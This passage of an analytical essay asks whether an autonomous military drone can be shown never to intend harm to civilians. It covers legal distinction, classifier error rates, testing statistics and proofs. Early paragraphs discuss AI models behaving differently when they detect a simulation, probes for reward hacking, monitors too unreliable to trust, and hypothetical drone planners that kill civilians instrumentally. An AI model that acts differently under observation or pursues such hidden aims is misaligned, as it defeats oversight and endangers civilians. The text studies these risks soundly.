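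An inspector would want to know this, because a drone planner that detects it is in a simulator might spare the simulated family for that reason alone. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards whatever text helps the second copy reconstruct the numbers, and does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description such as "expects the house to be empty" is therefore a lead to check by other means.

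An inspector who knows what to look for can use a simpler tool called a probe, a small program trained to recognise one pattern in the activations. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and has built probes that detect it in a running model. Somebody could try to build a probe for plans that use a civilian's death as a means. They would need many examples of a model making such plans, presumably from simulations, and would have to show that the probe also works on plans unlike those examples.

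Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar assessment of monitoring in general: many of the techniques are new, nobody understands their limits well, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

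Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to combine all these kinds of evidence into a single argument about misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that conflict with what the developers intended. It argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the *expected harm* is low, and it acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Variant A would be of this second kind, because the drone might behave well everywhere except beside a garrison that it could frighten into surrender.

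METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed parts of the review, but did neither.

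Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. An army could not apply this reasoning to the depot drone, which needs no unusual capability to kill a family because the army has already given it missiles.

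## Recognising a non-combatant

A guarantee about a drone's intentions protects non-combatants only to the extent that the drone's beliefs about the people it detects are correct. In variant C of the depot case, those beliefs are wrong, so the family dies however good the drone's aims are.

### Who the law protects

The law defines civilians by exclusion. The ICRC's *Civilian person* defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone outside the armed forces who is not part of a *levée en masse*, a population that takes up arms against an invader. In other armed conflicts, a civilian is anyone outside both the armed forces and organised armed groups.

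Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, a phrase the treaties do not define. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, gives the ICRC's reading. An act must meet three conditions:

1. It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
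2. The act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, directly causes that harm.
3. Its specific purpose is to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

Whether someone is a lawful target also depends on timing. A farmer who plants a roadside bomb is a lawful target while he prepares the attack, travels to the road, plants the bomb and travels back. His protection then returns, even if he has done the same thing many times. Melzer's reason is that a civilian's past conduct does not reliably predict what he will do next. But a member of an armed group whose continuing role is to fight remains a target until he gives up that role. Two sleeping men could therefore look identical but have different legal status.

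Melzer's guidance is not binding, and some military lawyers reject it. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, objects that it gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns and limits direct participation largely to acts resembling those of regular combatants. A programmer has to choose a definition before anyone can test whether the drone applies it correctly.

The law also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly hurt to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the test is whether an attacker *should* recognise that they are out of the fight, so the attacker's actual belief does not matter. A proof about a drone's choices could therefore hold even if the drone shot someone whom any competent observer would have recognised as surrendering.

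What an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available at the time. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear a wounded man scream, with the pilot of a fast jet, who cannot. The law requires less of the pilot. By the same reasoning, it would require less of a drone with poor sensors. But attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Wood denies that a system's limitations excuse unlawful attacks.

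If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, or whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, the attacker must presume that the person is protected. Melzer requires less certainty than a criminal trial does, and the level depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

### What sensors can and cannot settle

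Some of these judgements depend mostly on what a camera can detect, but others depend on facts that may not appear in the picture.

| Person near the depot | What sensors might detect | What the person's status depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier with his hands up | His posture, and a rifle on the ground | Mostly what the sensors detect |
| A soldier lying still | A uniform and a warm body | Whether he can still fight |
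| A man in ordinary clothes with a rifle | The rifle | Whether he belongs to the garrison or is using the rifle to fight |
| A woman on a telephone | The telephone | Whether she is directing mortar fire or talking to her sister |
| A family carrying boxes | The boxes | What is in them, who needs it and when |

The last row adds a complication to variant C. Wood notes that carrying supplies to combat units can count as direct participation. The adults might be lawful targets if the boxes held ammunition for guards who were already fighting, but not if the boxes held the family's dinner plates. Even if software correctly recognised everyone in the yard as a civilian, that would not establish whether the adults were lawful targets.

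Wood argues that recognising a non-combatant seldom legally requires reading people's intentions, which critics often say machines cannot do. A fighter who wants to surrender has to express this clearly, for instance by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and the enemy does not have to guess what he wants. Software can recognise such gestures, and some South Korean sentry guns reportedly have this ability.

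For wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests treating everyone as a civilian until conclusive evidence shows otherwise. The drone would look for a weapon and then for its use, such as aiming it at friendly troops. This would spare many real participants, including lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone. But it would also protect a child with a toy gun or a young man cleaning a firearm, provided neither pointed the gun at a soldier. Wood gives both in *The Problem with Killer Robots* as examples of people a machine might misjudge.

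Wood goes further in that earlier paper, arguing that if robots can move closer, examine people carefully and shoot more accurately than soldiers, they have little need to kill anyone, so making them lethal would violate the ban on unnecessary harm.

### Sharkey's objection

The roboticist Noel Sharkey thinks no machine can reliably make these distinctions. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) lists three things robots lack. The first is adequate sensing, because their cameras and infrared sensors might detect a person but could establish little else about them. The second is a definition of "civilian" that a programmer can turn into code. The legal definition specifies only who is *not* a civilian, and applying it takes common sense. The third is common sense itself, along with an awareness of what is happening on the battlefield. Sharkey suspected that human-level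 discrimination might be computationally intractable, though he did not rule out a surprise.

His point about sensing has held up least well. In 2012 he expected that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years, but Wood maintains that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. Learned systems also partly avoid the second problem, since engineers can train them on labelled pictures without writing a definition. But somebody has to label the pictures, and adding more will not supply facts that pictures cannot show, such as what a woman on a telephone is saying.

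Common sense is harder to assess. Modern AI models can reason about a scene in ways that Sharkey did not expect, and might infer from a cooking pot and two small children that the people in the yard are a family. This inference would help the family in variant C, but it would still be a guess about strangers, made at dusk, and an enemy who knew how the software worked could stage the scene.

A different reply is to accept most of what Sharkey says about machines and restrict where armies may use them. The philosopher Susanne Burri, quoted at length in Arandjelović's *A case for "killer robots"* (2023), argues that an autonomous weapon need not be a sophisticated moral reasoner, because a conscientious commander can restrict it to places where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. Arandjelović accepts the argument but finds the restriction unnecessary.

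For decades, navies have equipped many warships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The guns select targets by characteristics such as speed and heading, and a missile has no civilian status to assess. Other weapons home in on enemy radar signals or recognise the outline of a tank. Wood argues that in such cases, distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets is largely a matter of recognising objects.

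Sharkey's best example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar signal, checks whether the radar is friendly and, if it is not, dives into it. It cannot tell an air-defence site from a school with a radar on top, so it could correctly identify a radar and still kill the civilians underneath. Wood mentions a similar problem with anti-tank weapons that detect heavy engines by sound, since they may attack a bulldozer or a tractor. Civilians can be at risk at sea too, as they were when the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner.

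Burri's reply therefore works for some weapons in some places, but it relies on the commander to know who is there and to stop the mission if that changes. A commander could use it to justify sending the drone against an isolated depot in a desert, but not against a depot with a family next door, particularly if the drone may also fire on guards.

### The school at Minab

People can get these judgements badly wrong too, even about a stationary building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

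The Pentagon has not released its review, so the findings are known only from officials who described it to Bloomberg. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish its investigation after 3 November at the earliest.

Pentagon investigators reportedly attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reporting, the United States had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military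 intelligence database.

Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Maven is a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is too simple. On this account, people had entered a classification that was or became false, other people had corrected it in the wrong place, and some of the strike's planners assumed that software would catch the error; no program mistook a picture of a school for one of a barracks. The missiles did not choose their own targets either.

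The case is still close to variant C. Nothing in the reported findings suggests that anyone wanted to hit a school, and the evidence that could have saved the children was a note in another database. An inspector who could read everyone's intentions would presumably have found an intention to destroy a military facility, and would have had no reason to object.

### A good classifier in a village

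Armies seldom publish how often their recognition software mistakes civilians for fighters, and public measurements from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. In Wood's main example, discussed below, a drone recognises combat dress with "high" reliability and weapons with "medium" reliability, but he gives no percentages for either. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as one simple measure that engineers can easily derive. A calculation with invented but generous figures shows one reason why.

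Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people in a village, of whom 20 are fighters. Its software correctly flags 95% of fighters and correctly clears 99% of civilians. Then:

```
fighters flagged   = 0.95 × 20  = 19
civilians flagged  = 0.01 × 980 = 9.8
civilian share     = 9.8 / (19 + 9.8) = 34%
```

About a third of the people the drone flags are civilians, even though the software is right about 99% of civilians. This happens because there are so many more civilians for it to be wrong about. With the same software, the share changes enormously with the number of fighters in the crowd:

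| Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |

An army that tested the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would find that only 1% of the people it flagged were civilians. That figure would badly understate the share of civilians among the people it flagged in the village.

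If the drone fires at everyone it flags, it attacks about 29 people, including ten or so civilians. A checker that examines only the drone's choices would call all 29 attacks "innocent", because the drone believes each target is a fighter. The stricter rule, that the drone may fire only if it *believes* there are no non-combatants in the blast area, would not help, because the same software supplies that belief.

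The legal presumption ought to prevent these attacks. A one-in-three chance that someone is a civilian is surely doubt in the ordinary sense, so a flag alone should not justify shooting. But the drone cannot work out that chance from its camera alone. It also needs an estimate of how many fighters are in the village, which has to come from intelligence that may be old or wrong.

Engineers can make the software more cautious. Suppose a stricter setting clears 99.9% of civilians but flags only 60% of fighters. The drone then flags 12 of the 20 fighters and about one civilian, so civilians make up roughly 8% of those flagged. Eight fighters escape, compared with one at the original setting, and a commander under attack may not accept that.

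If the software looks at the same person twice, it will probably repeat its error, because whatever caused the error is usually still there. A man whose broom looks like a rifle will probably still be holding the broom a minute later. If the errors on the two looks were independent, the software would wrongly flag only about 0.1 civilians both times, while still catching 18 fighters. Moving closer or using a different kind of sensor should help more than repeating the same observation.

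An average error rate also doesn't show which people are most at risk. A Lieber Institute post on military biometrics (the measurement of faces, fingerprints and other bodily features) warns that designers build assumptions about the human body into scanners and matching thresholds, sometimes without enough thought for how much civilians vary. Software with a 1% error rate across a village could have a far higher rate for people with disabilities if, for instance, it tended to mistake crutches for weapons.

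### Does a known error rate make the killing deliberate?

The drone causes the deaths in the village by accident, but it is harder to say the same of a commander who knows the error rate and sends the drone anyway.

Mark Swiatek argues that using weapons that identify their targets by biometrics would require the deliberate targeting of non-combatants as a statistical necessity, because matching is probabilistic and false matches are part of how the system normally works. He recognises that one could defend this on the grounds that it kills fewer people than the accidents of ordinary war. But he thinks it may violate an older standard of right intention, which he traces to Augustine and considers a foundation of the law of war. If he is right, no army could honestly promise never to intend harm to non-combatants while using a weapon that selects people imperfectly.

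Wood defends the opposite view with an example. An enemy command centre in a city usually contains many soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. Suppose the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The commander knows that a guided bomb would kill everyone inside, and that a small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because its software confuses mops with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols.

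Wood argues that the commander aims both weapons at the command centre with the same intention. A bomb cannot distinguish between people, so if sending the drone violates the principle of distinction, dropping the bomb does too. In his view, the drone's mistakes are a side effect, like the bomb's blast, and the drone is the better choice because it kills fewer civilians.

Wood is right about intention, and Bratman's comparison of the two bombers helps to explain why. A commander who aimed at civilian deaths would have a reason to prefer the bomb, or to send the drone when more cleaners were at work. Wood's commander would be glad if the cleaners put down their mops, because the attack would succeed just as well. Swiatek's argument is also too broad. A surgeon who performs a thousand operations, each with a 1% risk of death, can expect about ten patients to die, but does not deliberately kill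 any of them.

Still, Swiatek points out a difference that the comparison with a bomb misses. The bomb kills a cleaner because he is near the target, so he would survive if he went home early, whereas the drone selects him and might follow him for as long as he carried the mop. It aims at a particular person who is in fact a civilian, though not *as* a civilian. Anyone who takes the presumption of civilian status seriously will ask who was supposed to give him the benefit of the doubt. Wood says that the drone is not an agent and only executes a process, so it has to be the commander, who will never see him.

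Wood's argument is also easier to accept for a single attack on a command centre than for a drone that patrols a village for a month. The drone's only targets are the people it flags, and in the example above about a third of them are civilians. At that rate it is difficult to say that the commander is directing the weapon at fighters.

Ashton's category of oblique intent, which covers side effects that an agent foresees as virtually certain, describes this more exactly. When the drone fires at one flagged person, there is about a 34% chance that he is a civilian, which is far from certain. But if its errors are independent, the chance that it will flag none of the 980 civilians is 0.99^980, or about 0.005%. A commander who sends it to the village with permission to fire at everyone it flags can therefore be almost certain that it will attack at least one civilian. By this definition, the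 commander obliquely intends civilian deaths, even though the drone never does.

The difference comes from the information each of them has. Engineers could give the drone its own error rate and an estimate of how many fighters are in the village, and forbid it to fire when the chance of hitting a civilian exceeds some limit. With a limit of 10%, it would not fire at anyone in the village based on a flag alone. It would have to look for better evidence, such as a person aiming a weapon, and would often find none.

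## What evidence could support the word "never"

An engineer can test whether a drone keeps its chance of hitting a civilian below 10%. "Never" is harder to test, because no set of trials includes every mission the drone will fly. The promise that a machine will never intend harm to non-combatants could also mean several things, each needing different evidence.

In its strictest sense, "never" means that a violation is logically impossible under certain stated assumptions. Fisher and Dennis use the word this way in their slides. Only a proof can support this claim, because a drone that has passed a million trials could still fail the next one. A proof also covers runs that nobody has tried, but each of its assumptions needs its own evidence.

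Other people use "never" to mean that they expect no violation during the machine's service life. This is a claim about frequency, so it depends on how many decisions the whole fleet will make. Civil aviation sets its standards in roughly this way. A common requirement for a critical aircraft system is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The paper adds that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armies also want protection from the enemy and rely on sophisticated technology for it.

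The weakest meaning of "never" is that the drone will intend such harm less often than soldiers do. Arkin's case for robots rests on this kind of comparison, which can be a sensible standard. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. But "less often than soldiers" describes this standard more honestly than "never" does.

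### Counting clean trials

Suppose the drone has the same chance, *p*, of a violation in every decision, and that the decisions are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run would be very surprising if *p* were large, so a tester can rule out any value of *p* that would make the run less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

```
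(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

If a machine completes 3,000 independent trials without a violation, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its violation rate. A drone with that rate would commit about ten violations in 10,000 decisions. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot establish that.

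Suppose a tester wants a 95% chance that the machine will make 10,000 decisions without a violation. If *p* is the chance of a violation in each decision, (1 − *p*)^10,000 must be at least 0.95, so *p* can be at most about 0.0000051, or 1 in 195,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the tester needs about 584,000 trials without a violation.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate | Expected violations in 10,000 decisions at that rate | Chance of none at that rate |
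|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 584,000 | 1 in 195,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time *t₀* without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is then t₀ / (t₀ + t), so after a clean run there is only a 50% chance of another equally long one. If we count decisions instead of hours, a drone with 3,000 clean trials has a 23% chance of getting through the next 10,000 decisions without failing, and it would need 190,000 clean trials to reach 95%. This is fewer than the 584,000 required by the rule of three because their method averages over all the failure rates that are still possible after the trials, while the rule of three assumes a rate close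 to the worst plausible one.

Testing cannot feasibly show that a system meets the most demanding reliability standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years.

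Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The depot drone may be one of these, since it might face only a few decisions a day about whether to attack. If simulating each decision took one minute, 584,000 trials would take about 400 days on one computer, or about four days on a hundred.

Someone also has to judge whether the planner intended harm in each trial, which is harder than judging whether a crash occurred. A strike on the depot may look lawful even if the planner chose it to kill the family. To apply Ward and colleagues' test, the engineers would have to run each such trial at least once more, with the family's deaths guaranteed whatever the planner did.

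Showing that a drone is better than soldiers could take far fewer trials. If soldiers deliberately attacked non-combatants in one decision out of 1,000, a little over 3,000 trials without such an attack would show that the drone did so less often. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one is very hard to find. The Army survey behind Arkin's comparison recorded attitudes, which cannot be converted into a rate of unlawful attacks per decision. The rate would also have to come from soldiers in situations like those the drone will face.

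### Why war breaks the assumptions

An army could therefore run the trials. But the calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use, that the violation rate stays the same and that the trials are independent, and war undermines each assumption.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must statistically represent the conditions in which people will use the system. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. This matters for variant A, in which the drone kills the family to make the garrison surrender, because the drone can fail in that way only where it would gain something from the deaths.

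Suppose one simulated mission in 1,000 offers such a gain. The 584,000 clean trials include only 584 in which the drone had any reason to kill a family. The upper bound on the violation rate in those situations is 3/584, or about 1 in 195. If the army later besieges a series of towns where every depot has a family next door and a garrison close to surrender, the same drone could commit about 51 violations in 10,000 decisions.

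The engineers could test many more such situations, but they would have to imagine them first. The simulator may also misrepresent how garrisons behave. In slides from 2021, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher warns that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. He considers evidence from such models weak.

An enemy makes rare faults more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary use would hardly ever trigger such a fault, but an enemy who discovered the trigger could use it every night. For example, an enemy who knew that the planner values surrenders could send false radio messages suggesting the garrison would give up if the house were hit, then film the result.

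Drones that run the same software also tend to fail together. Soldiers differ, so if one is willing to kill a family, the next may refuse. A thousand identical drones in the same situation will probably all make the same choice. The expected number of violations may be no higher than if the drones failed separately, but many could happen on the first night of an offensive, before anyone could ground the fleet.

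Having several different programs vote on each attack would help less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three programs vote once a second and each fails once in a million runs. The chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they are not. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

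Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are inherently difficult, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A family carrying boxes at dusk would presumably be difficult for any recognition software.

Updates cause a further problem, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. An army at war may need new software every few weeks, for instance to cope with jamming. If the army relied on testing alone, each version would need its own 584,000 trials without a failure.

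Littlewood and Strigini conclude that feasible amounts of testing add little to the confidence people had beforehand, so anyone who is very confident must have other reasons. The developers' record is one such reason, but it supports only limited confidence. By their formula, if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). An army whose first eight drones all met the standard could therefore be 90% confident about the ninth.

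### What computability theory rules out

A proof can provide stronger grounds for confidence than a track record, but a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 seems to make such proofs impossible. It concerns questions about what programs do, such as "does this program ever fire on a house?" No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

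The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for drones. To find out whether some program B ever stops, they could write a drone program with two steps:

```
run B
fire on the house
```

This drone fires on the house only if B stops. The checker's answer about the drone would therefore settle whether B stops. Turing showed that no procedure can always settle this, so there is no perfect checker.

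No procedure can check every program for harmful intentions either. Rice's theorem doesn't prove this directly, because it covers only behaviour, and two programs can behave identically even if only one of them lists the family's death among its intentions. But the same argument works if the second step is "add 'family dead' to the list of intentions".

An army does not have to judge every program, though. It can require engineers to write the drone's software in a form that makes a proof possible, such as a BDI agent with a limited number of situations, so that model checking can finish. It can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any drone that gets that result. This would exclude some harmless drones, which would cost the army money but not put the family at risk.

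Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use a related result to argue against armed robots. In their thought experiment, a villainess who claims to have reformed writes the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must detain her while it works out whether the software could ever send a train towards people working on the track. It must keep her in custody if the software could do this, and release her if not. The robot has all the information it needs and there is a right answer, but no program can find it in every case.

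Even a truthful promise that her software always finishes quickly would not help the robot. Given an input *n* symbols long, her program could run some other program for *n* steps and throw the switch only if that program stopped in time. Her program would always finish quickly, but to know whether any input throws the switch, the robot would have to know whether the other program ever stops.

In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some road convoys to make them crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, read the autopilot's code, and must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a morally acceptable choice exists.

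The mathematics is sound, but we can infer little from it about the depot drone, which judges people and buildings, not arbitrary programs. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases they construct may be rare and artificial, because the theorem concerns the worst case.

The theorem is also about *always* making the right choice, which is a stricter requirement than never harming the innocent. Suppose a drone tries one input after another on a convoy's autopilot and attacks only after finding one that makes the autopilot cause a crash. It will never attack a convoy whose autopilot is harmless. Given unlimited time, it would also catch every malicious autopilot, but in practice the crash would often happen before the drone found the input.

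Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody develop these weapons, and they worry that a government could misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". They still want the law to require a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check for any autonomous machine that needs official approval.

### Proofs have become cheaper

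That requirement would have been very expensive in 2014. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

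Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so the AI has to try again. This largely answers one of Littlewood and Strigini's two worries about proofs, that they might contain mistakes.

Proofs that are easy to produce also help with updates. If an AI can produce a new proof for each version of the software, the army can rely on the part that the proof covers without waiting for hundreds of thousands of clean trials.

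A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries cover only particular entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor and operating system. They establish that the programs exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, but a drone whose software had the same kind of proof could still fire on the house.

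Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They write for a company that does verification, so they have an interest in saying that this still takes expertise, but the example of the depot drone supports their claim. An AI may soon be able to prove almost any true statement about the drone's code, but somebody still has to decide which statement would mean that the drone never intends harm.

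### What a complete argument would have to assume

Littlewood and Strigini describe how to account cautiously for doubts about a proof's assumptions, by supposing that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. If a proof rests on ten independent assumptions and each is 99% likely to be true, they are all true with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.5% confidence in each. A false assumption will often do no harm, so the real risk may be much lower, but the proof cannot show that it is.

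The drone can monitor some of the assumptions itself. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, observe that regulators often assume engineers can identify a fixed set of hazards in advance, which may not be true of a complex autonomous machine. They propose that the machine keep checking whether it is within the limits under which regulators approved it. For example, it could detect that a sensor has slowed from 20 readings a second to 10. They admit that it is often harder to detect a sensor that reports on time but incorrectly, which is the kind of fault that would endanger the family. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) also recommends checks during operation, because reality may differ from what the designers assumed.

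A complete argument for the depot drone would have to state and support at least ten assumptions. The first seven concern whether the drone could intend harm to non-combatants. The last three are also needed if the promise is meant to keep the family alive.

1. The written property matches what people mean by intending harm to a non-combatant. It must exclude variant A even if the plan mentions only making the garrison *believe* that the family is dead. Lawyers and outside critics could test this by trying to devise harmful plans that satisfy the property.
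2. The drone can form the belief that an attack will harm a non-combatant, and its list of harms includes less obvious ones, such as burying people under a wall. Otherwise the property may hold only trivially.
3. The proof covers every component that makes plans. Nobody can yet supply such a proof for a planner that is a neural network.
4. Every command to fire passes through the components that the proof covers.
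5. The drone runs the same software that the engineers verified, and the processor and the proof checker work correctly. A proof about the compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler as well.
6. Nobody has tampered with the software, the rules or the mission data. Digital signatures and checks before each flight would support this, though less so once an enemy has captured a drone.
7. The engineers repeat the proof and the relevant tests after every update, before the drone flies again.
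8. The drone recognises non-combatants accurately enough in the place where it will operate. The supporting tests need a realistic mix of fighters and civilians, in conditions such as dusk, and must include deliberate attempts at deception.
9. The drone predicts the effects of its weapons accurately enough, including what happens to the house when the munitions in the depot explode. Engineers would have to compare its predictions with measurements from real explosions.
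10. The mission stays within the conditions that the engineers tested, and the drone stops attacking if it leaves them. The commander must know what those conditions are, and someone must test whether the drone detects the change in time.

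## What the law asks of the people who deploy the machine

If one of those assumptions is false and the family dies, prosecutors would examine the intentions of the commander who launched the drone, and perhaps those of the engineers and officials who cleared it for use. No court would try the drone itself, because the law of war places its duties on states and people.

### What the commander has to intend

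The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities. The prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to attack civilians. The attack does not have to kill anyone, so a commander who shells a crowded market and misses can still be guilty. Under Article 8, it is a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian losses "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage.

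Article 30 defines intention for crimes under the statute, unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it, or if she is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The second condition resembles the oblique intent that Ashton took from English law.

In variant B of the depot case, a commander who knows that the explosion will bury the family has not committed the first crime, because she directed the attack at the depot. She has committed the second only if the deaths were clearly excessive compared with the value of destroying the munitions. In variant C, the software mistook the family for guards, and a commander who shared the mistake did not intend to attack civilians. In variant A, the drone fired on the house to force a surrender, which would plainly be a crime if a soldier did it. But the commander ordered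 an attack on the depot, so she did not intend the attack on the house unless she knew that the planner would do such a thing.

Commanders of soldiers can be convicted on a lower standard of fault. Under Article 28, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her control if she *should have known* about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. That rule assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. A commander could go to prison for badly supervising a soldier who shot the family to frighten the garrison, but the article might not cover the same carelessness about a drone.

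Her position is worse if she knows the drone's error rate. In the village example, where the drone wrongly flagged 1% of the 980 civilians, she could be almost certain that it would attack at least one. A prosecutor could argue that attacks on civilians will happen "in the ordinary course of events". Her lawyer would answer that she sent the drone after fighters, and that expecting it to hit some unidentified civilian differs from making civilians the object of the attack. Both readings fit the statute, and no international court seems to have tried a commander for what an autonomous weapon did.

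The prosecutor's reading also has the odd consequence that intent depends on how many commanders share the work. Suppose ten commanders divide the village between them, and each sends the same drone to a part with 98 civilians. Each commander faces a 63% chance that her drone will attack a civilian, which is far from certain. On the prosecutor's reading, none of them intends such an attack, even though the village suffers the same attacks as it would under one commander.

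### Does recklessness count?

The ten commanders would have more to fear if recklessness, consciously taking an unjustified risk, were enough for the crime. Lawyers disagree about whether it is.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids "wilfully" attacking civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on it in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that a reckless attack is wilful, but a negligent one is not. By that standard, a commander who lets a drone shoot everyone it flags, knowing that about a third of them are civilians, would face a serious risk of conviction.

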